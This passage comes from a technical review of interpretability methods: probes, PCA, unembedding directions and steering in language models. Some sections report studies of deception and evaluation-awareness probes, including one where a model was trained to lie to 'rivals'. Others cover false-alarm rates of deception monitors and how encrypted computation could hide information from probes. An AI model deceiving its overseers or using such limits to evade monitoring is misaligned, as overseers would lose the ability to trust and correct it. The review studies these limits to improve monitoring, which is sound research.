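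Training on several datasets and testing on a held-out one raised the average to between 0.73 and 0.91 in five models trained to follow instructions. The average stayed between 0.50 and 0.56 in the three GPT-2 models. These models are smaller and were not trained to follow instructions, so it is unclear from this study which difference explains their lower scores.

Deception probes show the same drop. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trained them on pairs of conversations in which the assistant's answer was identical but the system prompt marked one as honest and the other as deceptive. Three of the five probes scored 1.000 on held-out pairs, but the best scored 0.722 on two new datasets pooled. In the pooled data, four probes scored above 0.95 where the system prompt again determined which replies were deceptive, but the best scored 0.706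 where the content of the reply determined it. Most likely, the probes had learned to recognise a deceptive context, which is a property of the input.

The paper notes that an earlier probe scored 0.964 on the harder dataset with the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, and suggests model size as the reason. Training data may matter as much. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that eight earlier lie and deception probes, all linear, differ mainly in their training data. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) traced probe failures on Gemma 3 models to narrow training data. Probes trained on texts in varied styles averaged 0.979 to 0.983 on new styles.

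A probe can transfer perfectly to new subjects by picking up a superficial pattern. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. However, there were only 12 facts per subject, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned a template common to all the lies.

Researchers also use probes to look for evaluation awareness, meaning that a model distinguishes tests from real use. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) rewrote prompts from ordinary use in the format of a benchmark, such as multiple choice. A standard probe misclassified 94.5% of them as tests. When the training data included both test and ordinary prompts in both formats, the error fell to 7.2%. Both probes predict where a prompt came from, rather than what the model will do with it.

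*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests the prediction of behaviour more directly. Before the model begins to reason, probes are used to predict whether it will emit a particular marker. The best of ten probes had a median AUROC of 0.661 over four benchmarks, and on two of them its confidence interval included chance (0.5). Another direction scored 0.931 on one benchmark and below 0.5 on another, so reporting only the first result would have been misleading.

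### When truth and compliance always coincide

Format and context were correlated in the evaluation prompts. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) examines the extreme case of such correlation, where two labels agree on every training example. In the main experiment, the system prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user claiming to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model is supposed to tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite.

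| User | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose one researcher trains a truth probe only on ally trials, where the model is expected to be honest, and another trains a probe for the prescribed answer on the same trials. Both use the same activations and labels, so they get the same weights. Neither more ally trials nor a perfect score on held-out ally trials would show whether the probe detects truth or the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

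On rival trials the labels are opposites, and exchanging the positives and negatives gives

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth.

On rival trials, where the prescribed answer is the false one, an ally-trained probe that scores 0.01 for truth scores 0.99 for the prescribed answer. A probe that tracks the prescribed answer would produce this result, so the 0.01 alone does not show that the model had stopped representing the truth.

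Jayabahu tested this by teaching Gemma-2-9B the game with reinforcement learning (training that rewards chosen outputs). Each prompt randomly assigned two letters to the two possible answers, so the same answer did not always correspond to the same output token. The trained model lied to rivals on every trial evaluated. At the last layer, probes trained only on ally trials averaged an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials, over three training runs. Probes trained on ally and rival trials together, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 in all three runs.

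The mixed-trained probe's success means that the activations must encode the true bit linearly. A linear probe could not recover the truth just by combining the prescribed answer with the user's role, because it would need a positive weight on the prescribed answer for allies and a negative one for rivals, and it has only one weight for both. Separating the labels may not account for the whole gain, because mixed training used about 700 examples and ally training about 350. Mixed training also requires labelled examples of deception, which may not exist for a model that has not yet been caught deceiving.

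Ally-trained probes did not fail on two other models, a Llama and a Mistral, which learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit. The probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth on these models.

The ambiguity also appeared without reinforcement learning, when Jayabahu instructed Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals and varied the wording of the instruction. For one wording, a probe fitted on that wording and a probe fitted on a reference wording both classified held-out ally trials perfectly. On rival trials, the first probe scored 0.080 for truth and the second scored 0.986. Across 14 wordings, probes refitted for each wording scored between 0.080 and 1.000, while the reference probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000. Researchers who refit a probe for each condition can therefore mistake a change in the probe for a change in the model.

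The prompt states the bit, so the mixed-trained probe might be reading a stored copy of the prompt. Jayabahu tested this with a version where the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. In an instructed Gemma-2-9B, probes trained on this version stayed at chance through layer 16 and rose to 1.000 in later layers, whereas probes could read a stated bit by layer 4. The delay is evidence against simple copying. But a probe trained on stated bits fell as low as 0.282 on inferred ones, so it had not learned a general truth direction. Also, none of the models tested on inferred bits reliably deceived rivals.

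The causal tests did not show that the model uses the information the mixed-trained probe reads. Adding that probe's direction to the activations of the reinforcement-trained Gemma made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful, even when the added vector was 1.35 times as long as a typical activation. Jayabahu also compared the mixed-trained and ally-trained directions in the instructed Gemma, on rival trials where the true bit was 1. The mixed-trained direction predicted truth better but had less effect on the answers. It moved the share of truthful answers between 37% and 52%, while the ally-trained direction moved it between 16% and 93%.

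A larger push on Qwen2.5-14B did raise the share of truthful answers on such trials to 57%. However, adding the same vector on every trial might only bias the model towards answering 1, which is the true answer on these trials, so the experiments don't show whether the model uses the true bit in this form.

### What a good score licenses

A good held-out score shows that a probe of a stated kind can predict the label from a given model's activations at a given layer and position, on inputs like those in the test set. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found one such direction in Llama 3.3 70B's activations at the end of a question. It ranks a question the model will answer correctly above one it will get wrong 83% of the time for trivia, 77% for Olympic medals and 50% for GSM8K, so no single figure describes how well the model's activations predict its mistakes.

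Anyone using a probe as a monitor also has to state how common the behaviour is, because this affects the share of alarms that are false and AUROC does not reflect it. For example, if a deception probe has an AUROC of 0.98 and its scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, the formula in the previous section puts the class averages 2.9 standard deviations apart. A threshold that catches 90% of deceptive replies then also flags about 5% of honest ones. If half of all replies are deceptive, about 95% of alarms are correct. If only 10 in 10,000 replies are deceptive, the monitor catches 9 of them and raises about 520 false alarms.

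## Do the dimensions with the most variance matter most?

A probe can only find properties that a researcher has thought to label. PCA needs no labels, and researchers often study the top few directions it finds and drop the rest. This is a good way to compress data, but using it to find out what a model computes assumes that the directions with the most variance are also the most important.

### How PCA ranks directions

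PCA takes four steps:

1. Subtract the average activation from every activation.
2. Compute the covariance matrix Σₕ of all the activations pooled together.
3. Find the directions v for which Σₕv = λv. These directions, the principal components, are at right angles to one another, and each λ is the variance of the scores on its v.
4. Sort the components by λ and keep the first k. Their λs divided by the sum of all the λs give the share of variance kept.

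No other k-dimensional subspace comes closer to the centred activations, in average squared distance, than the one spanned by the top k principal components. But principal component analysis doesn't take into account the layers that use the activations, so this guarantee doesn't extend to the model's behaviour.

The two-unit refusal example shows what can go wrong. With equally many refusals and compliances, the pooled covariance matrix has 1.25 and 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 off it, which gives these components:

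| Component | Share of variance | AUROC for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| (0.76, 0.65) | 86% | 0.66 |
| (0.65, −0.76) | 14% | 0.84 |

A researcher who keeps the top component retains 86% of the variance and discards the better predictor of refusal.

Variance also depends on scale, which is partly arbitrary. Multiplying a unit's value by 10 and dividing the weights applied to it by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged on every input, but makes the unit's variance 100 times larger. So a unit's variance does not by itself show how important the unit is. Variance and importance might still go together in trained networks, which experiments can test.

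### An easy feature and a hard one

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks in which they knew how much each feature mattered. In their simplest experiment, a four-layer MLP receives 32 binary inputs and produces two outputs. The first output should equal one of the inputs. The second should equal the parity of four other inputs, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The remaining 27 inputs are noise. The two features, the copied input and the parity, are statistically independent, and each determines one output. The trained network got both outputs right on all held-out inputs.

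Lampinen and colleagues then regressed the activations of the last hidden layer on each feature's value, which is an encoding probe with one feature. The follow-up paper *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. In a plot of the top two principal components, the activations form two clusters, one for each value of A, and parity makes no visible difference. Someone who saw only this plot might conclude that the network computes nothing but A.

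When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two components, the network still copied A perfectly, but its parity output fell to chance and stayed there until they kept at least four. When they dropped the top components instead, the parity output degraded less than the copy of A.

They also tested whether these directions affect the outputs. For each feature, they took the difference between the activations predicted with and without it, and added multiples of this difference to the last hidden layer. Each difference vector could flip its own feature's output on every test input, and the other output changed only when the push along the parity direction was extremely large. Flipping parity took a smaller push than flipping A, which fits parity's lower variance. For a yes-or-no feature, variance grows with the square of the mean difference, so a tenth of the variance means a difference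 about a third as long. A push of a given length therefore had more influence on parity along the low-variance direction than on A along the high-variance direction.

### Where the difference in variance comes from

The order of learning partly explains the gap in variance. The network learned to copy A almost at once and learned parity much later. The variance explained by A kept growing long after the network had learned to copy it, especially while its performance on parity was improving fastest. To separate order from difficulty, Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on parity first and added A afterwards. This narrowed the gap, but A still explained more variance than parity.

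A network can also represent a hard feature in several ways. For example, XOR is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute it as "at least one, and not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The two methods produce different intermediate results, and each discards information that the other keeps, so no transformation can fully convert one set of results into the other. Some of the variance involved in computing a hard feature therefore comes from intermediate results, and a regression on the feature's final value does not capture it.

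Lampinen and colleagues included that variance by regressing the activations on all 16 settings of the four parity inputs. The gap remained large in networks that had learned both features together, but disappeared in those that had learned parity first. Neither cause alone was enough to explain the gap.

Features present in 10% of the training inputs also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. Part of the gap arises because a feature present in a share p of inputs contributes p(1 − p) times the squared distance between the mean activations with and without it. That factor is 0.25 for the common feature and 0.09 for the rare one.

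The bias does not always favour the simpler feature. In ResNets, image networks whose layers add to a running total much as transformer layers do, an object's shape explained more variance than its colour, although the networks learned colour sooner. The small networks slightly favoured the hard feature when trained with Adam and moderate dropout (randomly switching off units). In transformers, features that came earlier in the model's output tended to explain more variance. Because so many factors affect variance, no simple correction can turn it into a measure of importance.

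These biases also affect classifiers trained on the activations. Lampinen and colleagues trained classifiers to predict a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. Similarly, a deception probe could mainly detect deceptive system prompts rather than deceptive replies if the prompts affect the activations more strongly.

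Treating all dimensions equally, whatever their variance, would not solve the problem, because it would give noise as much weight as parity. The small network has two outputs, so at most two dimensions of its last hidden layer can affect them, and Lampinen and colleagues note in the 2025 follow-up that much of the rest is noise. Interventions help confirm that a direction matters, but researchers usually use PCA, regression or clustering to choose which directions to test, so they may never test a feature that these methods miss.

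### Computing with encrypted numbers

*Representation biases* also describes an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. A toy version, far too small to be secure, uses a secret odd number such as 101. To encrypt a bit, add a small even number and a multiple of 101:

- 1 becomes, for example, 1 + 6 + 707 = 714.
- 0 becomes, for example, 0 + 4 + 404 = 408.

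The decrypted bit is 1 if dividing the number by 101 leaves an odd remainder, and 0 if the remainder is even. The number 714 leaves 7, so the bit is 1, and 408 leaves 4, so the bit is 0.

Someone who doesn't know the secret can calculate with these numbers. Their sum, 1,122, leaves a remainder of 11, which is odd, so it decrypts to 1, the XOR of the two bits. Their product, 291,312, leaves 28, which is even, so it decrypts to 0, the result of "1 and 0". XOR and "and", together with the constant 1, are enough to build any logical circuit. The method works as long as the small numbers used to hide the bits don't add up to more than 101, and real schemes have ways to keep them small enough.

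With realistic numbers, a linear probe on the intermediate values would do no better than guessing, and PCA would mostly find the random multiples, but the calculation would still be correct every time. A system can therefore use information that no simple probe can detect.

This example shows that a system can hide its computations in this way, but it gives no reason to think that trained language models do. Lampinen and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical purposes, and suggest that similar computational demands may lead brains and trained networks towards simpler formats.

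### Replacing part of a model with its top components

If low-variance dimensions were unimportant, a model should behave the same without them, including on new kinds of input. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using small transformers that complete strings of nested brackets. The strings used 20 types of bracket, nested at most 10 deep in the training data, and the model had to close each bracket with the right type.

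Friedman and colleagues simplified the attention head in the model's second layer. An attention head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position it can attend to, and it attends most where the dot product of query and key is largest. They collected keys and queries from 1,000 training strings and found their main directions with a singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA. They then projected every key and query onto the top few directions while the model ran.

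With only four dimensions, the simplified model's predictions matched the original's nearly 100% of the time on new strings with familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, the original's accuracy was about 75%. An eight-dimensional version did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original still succeeded. The simplification seems to have kept coarse information, such as whether the depth is odd or even, and lost the finer distinctions needed for harder strings.

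Low variance is one possible explanation. Another is that PCA computed the directions from training strings, which contained no very deep nesting, so it could not have found the dimensions that encode such nesting. Friedman and colleagues consider both explanations, but their experiments don't distinguish between them.

They found a similar gap in larger character-level models trained on Java code, where they simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, although deeper nesting within Java made no clear difference. When they cut one head's keys and queries from 64 dimensions to 16, agreement on words that had appeared earlier in the code fell to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages. That head appears to copy earlier text, which requires attending to exactly the right place. These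 models are small by current standards, so the size of the effect in large language models is unknown.

### Directions that the output layer reads

Another way to choose directions is to look at the weights that read them. This is easiest at the last layer, where, apart from a rescaling, only the unembedding matrix W stands between the residual stream and the token scores, or logits. The singular value decomposition writes this matrix as a sum:

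W = σ₁a₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂a₂v₂ᵀ + …

The vectors vᵢ are orthogonal directions in activation space. Moving an activation one unit along vᵢ changes the logits by σᵢaᵢ, where aᵢ is a unit vector over the vocabulary. The singular value σᵢ therefore measures how strongly the unembedding amplifies that direction. One could define a readout subspace as the span of the directions with the largest singular values.

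But large changes in the logits need not change the prediction. Suppose that a model has two units and four tokens, and that its activation after "She poured the milk into the" is (2, 0):

| Token | Weights in W | Logit | After adding (1, 0) | After adding (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | (3, 0.5) | 6 | 9 | 6.5 |
| glass | (3, −0.5) | 6 | 9 | 5.5 |
| seven | (−3, 0.5) | −6 | −9 | −5.5 |
| quickly | (−3, −0.5) | −6 | −9 | −6.5 |

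The singular values are 6 for (1, 0) and 1 for (0, 1). A push along (1, 0), the strongly amplified direction, leaves "cup" and "glass" at about 50% each. A push of the same size along (0, 1) raises "cup" to 73%, because it changes the difference between the logits of the only two likely tokens.

Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, found this pattern in ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. Xu sorted the singular directions into 20 equal bands and replaced the activation's component in one band at a time with its average over other texts. Changes in the band with the smallest singular values moved the logits less than random changes of the same length, but changed the predicted probabilities several times as much on average. They changed which token was most probable in 25–48%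 of texts, compared with 10–29% for random changes.

In a typical text, removing the bottom band raised the loss (the negative log probability of the actual next token) no more than a random change did. A tenth of the texts accounted for most of the average excess over a random change. The strongly amplified directions also matter. In nine of the ten models, removing the top band raised the loss at least as much as removing the bottom one.

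Xu also measured whether activations vary mostly along the directions that the unembedding amplifies. Just before the final layer's output, the band of directions it amplifies most held 1.3 to 3.4 times its proportional share of the variance, and the band it amplifies least held 1.5 to 6.6 times its share. Most bands in between held their share or less. Late activations are therefore not simply concentrated in a readout subspace, because they also vary disproportionately along the directions that the unembedding amplifies least.

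Xu also tested PCA directly. Changes within the highest-variance subspace affected the prediction 2.0 to 7.6 times as much as random changes of the same length, so variance is some guide to importance at the last layer. However, relative to the change in the logits, they had 0.4 to 2.5 times the effect of random changes, while changes in the bottom band had 12 to 38 times the effect. Ranking dimensions by variance or singular value would therefore miss part of what determines the choice between the most likely tokens.

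A study posted on an online forum measures the angle between the main variance axes and the unembedding row for the token that the model is about to produce. In 18 models, the angle was roughly 84–87°. The post's interpretation is that the largest variation points away from the prediction. But in a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction has about a 97% chance of lying between 88° and 92° from any given axis. Nearly perpendicular angles are therefore normal, and if the reported angles are to single axes, the predicted token's direction is closer to them than a random direction would usually be.

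### The J-space

A change in an earlier layer passes through the later layers before it reaches the output, so the unembedding alone doesn't show how much the change matters. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) use derivatives to estimate how a tiny change in a given layer's residual stream would change the final residual stream at the same position and at later ones. They average these matrices of derivatives over positions and 1,000 prompts, then multiply the average by the unembedding.

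This gives one vector for every token in the vocabulary. An activation's dot product with the vector for "soccer" estimates how strongly the activation disposes the model to output "soccer" now or later, averaged over many contexts. The J-space is the set of all sums of positive multiples of a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25.

The J-space is not a linear subspace, because each of its points can combine only a limited number of token vectors. Adding two points can give one that needs 50 vectors, which puts it outside the J-space. There are more tokens than dimensions, so the vectors together may span the whole residual stream, and only this limit makes the J-space small.

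Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The J-space point nearest to an activation accounted for at most 10% of the activation variance at any layer. Gurnee and colleagues don't give a matching percentage for behaviour, but they do compare the effects of the parts inside and outside the J-space in one experiment. They recorded a vector for each of many concepts and split it into a J-space part, which held a median of 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. They then asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it, and used one of the two parts to swap the chosen item for another. Swapping with the J-space part moved the new item into the model's five most probable answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

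Two features of the design make this gap less surprising. The vectors that define the J-space come from effects on the output, so they should influence what the model says. Gurnee and colleagues also rescaled both changes to the same size. A part with 6–7% of the variance has only about a quarter of the length of the whole vector, so rescaling enlarged it roughly fourfold relative to the remainder. The experiment therefore shows that the J-space part has much more effect for its size, but not how much each part contributes at its natural size. In a more informative control, Gurnee and colleagues held the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values throughout the run, and the remainder's small effect disappeared. This means the remainder influenced the answer only through the J-space.

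Suppressing the J-space made the model struggle with complex reasoning, but according to Anthropic's summary the model could still speak fluently, recall simple facts and use correct grammar. The rest of the activation therefore supports a good deal of behaviour. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to continue a passage set in the past, it chose a word in the right tense, although "past" never appeared among the top J-space readings. "Past" did appear there when they asked the model when the events took place.

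## Does the direction that predicts a behaviour also change it?

A direction can predict a behaviour whether or not the model responds to changes along it. The usual test is steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model runs:

h′ = h + a‖h‖w.

Here w is the direction, ‖h‖ is the length of the activation, and a sets the strength. With a = 0.1, the added vector is a tenth as long as the activation.

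A hard enough push along almost any direction changes what a model writes, often by making it incoherent. If one direction shifts sentiment more than another at the same a, it may simply disturb the model more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compare directions at a fixed side effect. They apply each push to 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences and measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities without the push (p) and with it (q):

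K = average over sentences of Σ p(t) log(p(t)/q(t)),

where the sum runs over all tokens t. K is zero if the push changes nothing. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at a K of 0.001 to 0.003, about the size of a shift from 50:50 to 53:47 between two tokens. They tried several strengths for each direction and interpolated to find its effect at the chosen K. This removes the most obvious unfairness, though two directions with equal side effects on Wikipedia may still disturb the test prompts unequally.

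### Between the best probe and the mean difference

The directions came from the regularised family (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ, which approaches the mean difference as λ grows. The best probes had λ near τ, the average within-class variance of a unit. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the gap between the log probabilities of a true answer and the most likely false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the log odds of positive versus negative words after the opening of a review and the phrase "Overall, the experience was". The table gives each effect as a multiple of the mean difference's effect at the same K.

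| Concept | Model | λ = τ | λ = 10τ | λ = 100τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.21 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma-3-12B | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.76 | 1.21 | 1.29 |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.79 | 1.42 | 1.51 |
| Sentiment | Gemma-3-12B | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.16 |

Steering Llama with the best truthfulness probe had about a fifth of the effect of steering with the mean difference, although the probe was much better at telling true answers from false ones. In all six rows, steering worked best at a larger λ than probing did. Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the comparison at ten layers of each model. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing was.

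Geometry accounts for much of this. If the behaviour responds only to the part of a push that lies along the mean difference Δ, a push of length a along w has an effect proportional to a times the cosine of the angle between w and Δ. In the two-unit refusal example, the discriminant is 39 degrees from Δ, so a push of the same length has 78% of the effect. In the real models, the cosine at the probe end of the family was only 0.25 to 0.46. Holding the side effect fixed allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard there, too little to make up for the smaller cosine. This account correctly predicted where the best steering directions lay in all six cases. It underestimated several effects, especially in Gemma, so parts of the push at right angles to Δ must matter too.

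It is less certain how close the best steering direction lies to the mean difference. For sentiment, an intermediate direction beat the mean difference by 27–56% on data not used to choose it. But Sadeghi and Becker computed these directions from long review extracts, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. When they recomputed the directions from the steering prompts, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell to 31% in Qwen. The direction at λ = τ also got worse, producing only 22–54% of the mean difference's effect.

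The result also depends on how the activation is changed. Sadeghi and Becker also tried rotating the activation towards the direction, which leaves its length unchanged. Steering again worked better with directions closer to the mean difference in the four combinations where rotation could reach the chosen K. This time an intermediate direction was clearly better for truthfulness in Llama and Qwen. However, for intermediate directions, the method rotated activations more on task prompts than on neutral sentences, which gave these directions an advantage that K did not capture.

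### Carrying a direction to another model

Prediction and steering also differ in how well they survive a move between models. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the activations of two models, A and B, on 12,800 neutral texts. If h_B ≈ Mh_A + b, then moving A's activation by δ moves the mapped activation by Mδ, so a steering direction travels through M. A probe has to travel the other way, because scoring an activation from B with A's probe means first mapping it back to A. If h_A ≈ Nh_B + c, then

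w·h_A ≈ (Nᵀw)·h_B + constant,

and the transferred probe is Nᵀw. This is a practical case of the distinction that Yao and colleagues draw between reading vectors and added vectors.

The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. The transferred mean differences kept 44–93% of the steering effect of the target's own mean difference. In 11 of 12 cases, this was a smaller share than the probe kept. The two percentages are not quite comparable, because AUROC cannot exceed 1. On the d′ scale, which has no upper limit, the probes kept 65–79%, still the larger share in 9 of 12 cases. The maps also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts worse than neutral text, which could explain some of the lost steering effect. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had fixed in advance.

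### Steering towards "I don't know"

Abstentions can be counted directly. Sadeghi and Becker gave the same three models 4,000 trivia questions from the PopQA dataset and allowed them to answer "I don't know". Each model gave its most probable answer and five randomly sampled answers. When none of the six was correct, Sadeghi and Becker called a wrong answer uncertain if it recurred in at most two of the samples and confident if it recurred in at least four. The steering direction was the mean activation on questions where none of the six answers was correct, minus the mean on questions where at least one was.

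| Increase in abstention, percentage points | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Confident errors | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Correct answers | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Uncertain errors, random direction with the same K | 7 | 9 | 1 |

Steering therefore removed many of the errors where the model was uncertain, but few of the others. It did not help the model answer correctly. Among questions the model had answered wrongly even though one of its samples was correct, steering corrected 3–11%, compared with 6–9% for a random direction.

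For this concept, the probe's direction steered about as well as the mean difference in Qwen and Gemma, but not in Llama. Steering only the questions the probe flagged produced more abstentions on uncertain errors than steering every question more weakly, when both methods lost the same number of correct answers. In Qwen, steering only flagged questions raised abstentions on these errors by 25 points, compared with 12 for steering every question. In Gemma and Llama, the increase was 2 to 4 points larger with flagged questions only.

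### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

The cosine account assigns a direction the same effect on every prompt. In Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, a formula splits the effect on a single prompt into three factors. They measure a concept's expression, E, as the total probability of a chosen set of tokens, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. Let r be a list with a 1 for each of these tokens and a 0 for every other token, so that E = Σ rₜpₜ. A small push v then has its effect in three steps:

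1. The logits change by approximately Δz = Jv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation.
2. The softmax changes each probability by approximately pₜ(Δzₜ − m), where m is the average change in the logits, weighted by p. Raising all logits equally has no effect, so only differences from the average count.
3. Summing over the concept's tokens gives ΔE ≈ Σ rₜpₜ(Δzₜ − m), which is the covariance of r and Δz when tokens have probabilities p.

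A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

ΔE ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv).

The first factor, which Shafran and Geva call capacity, measures how much the push changes the logits of likely tokens relative to one another. The second, responsiveness, equals √(E(1 − E)), where E is the concept's probability before the push. It is largest when E is one half and close to zero when E is near 0 or 1. The third, alignment, is positive if the push favours the concept's tokens over the alternatives and negative if it favours the alternatives.

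The four-token model that completes "She poured the milk into the" shows how capacity, responsiveness and alignment combine. "Cup" and "glass" have probabilities of about 50% each, and the push (0, 1) raises the logit of "cup" by 0.5 and lowers that of "glass" by 0.5. The push's capacity is 0.5, the responsiveness of "cup" is 0.5 and its alignment is 1, so the formula predicts a rise of 25 percentage points. The actual rise is 23. For "glass", alignment is −1, and the same push lowers its probability by the same amount. The push (1, 0) raises both logits by 3, so its capacity is only about 0.01. "Seven" has a probability of about 3 in a million, which gives it a responsiveness of 0.002, so no small push can change its probability much.

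For a small push of strength α, the side effect on a given prompt, measured by the divergence K, is approximately ½α²σ(Jv)², where σ(Jv) is the capacity. If pushes along two directions are set to have the same K on that prompt, the product of strength and capacity is therefore the same for both. Responsiveness doesn't depend on the direction, so to this approximation any difference in their effects on the concept comes from alignment.

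### Few directions matter, and they change with the prompt

Shafran and Geva measured the factors in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, using 50 concepts. To find out how many directions the output is sensitive to, they computed the matrix G for which vᵀGv is the squared capacity of v, and summarised its eigenvalues λᵢ by

effective dimension = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

Ten equal eigenvalues with all others zero would give a value of 10. The medians were 23.3 for Qwen, 24.8 for Gemma, 30.1 for Mistral and 47.2 for Llama, or 0.7–1.2% of the residual stream's dimensions. The value was 8–13 in early layers and 37–97 in late ones.

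The remaining directions may still affect the output despite these numbers. If ten eigenvalues equal 1 and a thousand equal 0.01, the effective dimension is about 40, yet the thousand weak directions account for half of the sum of the eigenvalues. Shafran and Geva's conclusion that only a low-rank subspace affects the output is therefore stronger than their measure supports.

The sensitive directions also vary between prompts. For each concept, Shafran and Geva computed the direction that would best promote it at a particular activation, then compared these directions across unrelated texts. The directions were nearly perpendicular in early layers, and in most of the models their cosine similarities stayed below 0.2 even in late layers. A direction computed on one text kept less than 10% of its alignment on another in early layers, and at most 40% in later ones.

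If the best steering directions for many prompts are unit vectors with pairwise cosines of 0.2, each has a cosine of about 0.45 with their average. One fixed direction can therefore still push moderately the right way on most prompts, even if it isn't the best direction for any of them. A mean difference probably works this way.

The token at which a direction is added matters in the same way. Given "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", Shafran and Geva added a direction for "green" at different tokens. Capacity was highest at the final token, but alignment was 0.14 there and 0.88 at "green", seven tokens before the answer. The predicted effect on the answer was 3.2 times as large at "green" as at the final token.

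The prompt appears to limit what any of these pushes can achieve. As long as the text stayed reasonably fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that a push added went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5%. Pushes along random directions showed the same pattern, so the limit doesn't seem to come from the choice of direction.

In a larger test on 16,000 web texts, Shafran and Geva compared cases in the top and bottom quarters of each factor. Low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84%, low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, and low alignment could make steering suppress the concept. The formula guarantees something like this for tiny pushes, and in the experiment it still held for pushes of the size people use.

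Shafran and Geva then used capacity to build a better steering direction. They averaged G over the training texts, kept its 128 leading directions, and trained a linear probe restricted to the subspace they span. This "causal probe" raised the median steering score, which combines concept expression with fluency, by 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama. It detected the concept with a median accuracy of 90.4%, compared with 93.8% for an unrestricted probe. The plain mean difference often steered about as well as the causal probe. These results agree with Sadeghi and Becker's finding that ordinary probes put weight on directions that help prediction slightly and barely affect the output.

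High capacity still isn't evidence that the model uses a direction. In the invented network with activation (x, x, 0), the third unit has the highest capacity even though the network doesn't use it.

### Cases where reading works and steering fails

Some studies find no useful effect. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) studied mistakes on medical exam questions. Llama-3.1-8B often reasoned at length and then gave a wrong answer to a question that it got right in at least six of ten attempts. Liu calls this overthinking and trained a probe to distinguish it from other mistakes. The probe had an accuracy of 71.6% and an AUROC of 0.672, but always guessing the more common class would have been 66.7% accurate. A probe that distinguished overthinking from correct reasoning was 81.5% accurate.

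Liu then tried to correct the mistakes on 1,273 test questions with 29 steering configurations, which varied the direction, layer, strength and number of dimensions. None reliably raised accuracy. The main method changed it by −0.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to +2.4). Steering from wrong answers towards right ones along the component that all types of mistake shared lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. In the conditions that Liu examined in full, 38–56% of answers changed, so the steering was strong enough to affect the model's answers.

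The intervention may have failed partly because the probe read the last token of a finished response, when it was too late to correct the answer. At the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason, the same classification reached only 54.4%. The activations may therefore reflect a mistake as the model makes it, and adding a direction associated with correct answers would not necessarily make the model answer correctly. However, directions computed at the end of the prompt worked no better.

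Reading a behaviour from activations is still useful without steering. A separate probe that predicted whether an answer was correct had an AUROC of 0.610 on the test questions, slightly above the best simple uncertainty measure Liu tested (0.569). Keeping only the 60% of answers that the probe scored highest raised accuracy by 5.5 points.

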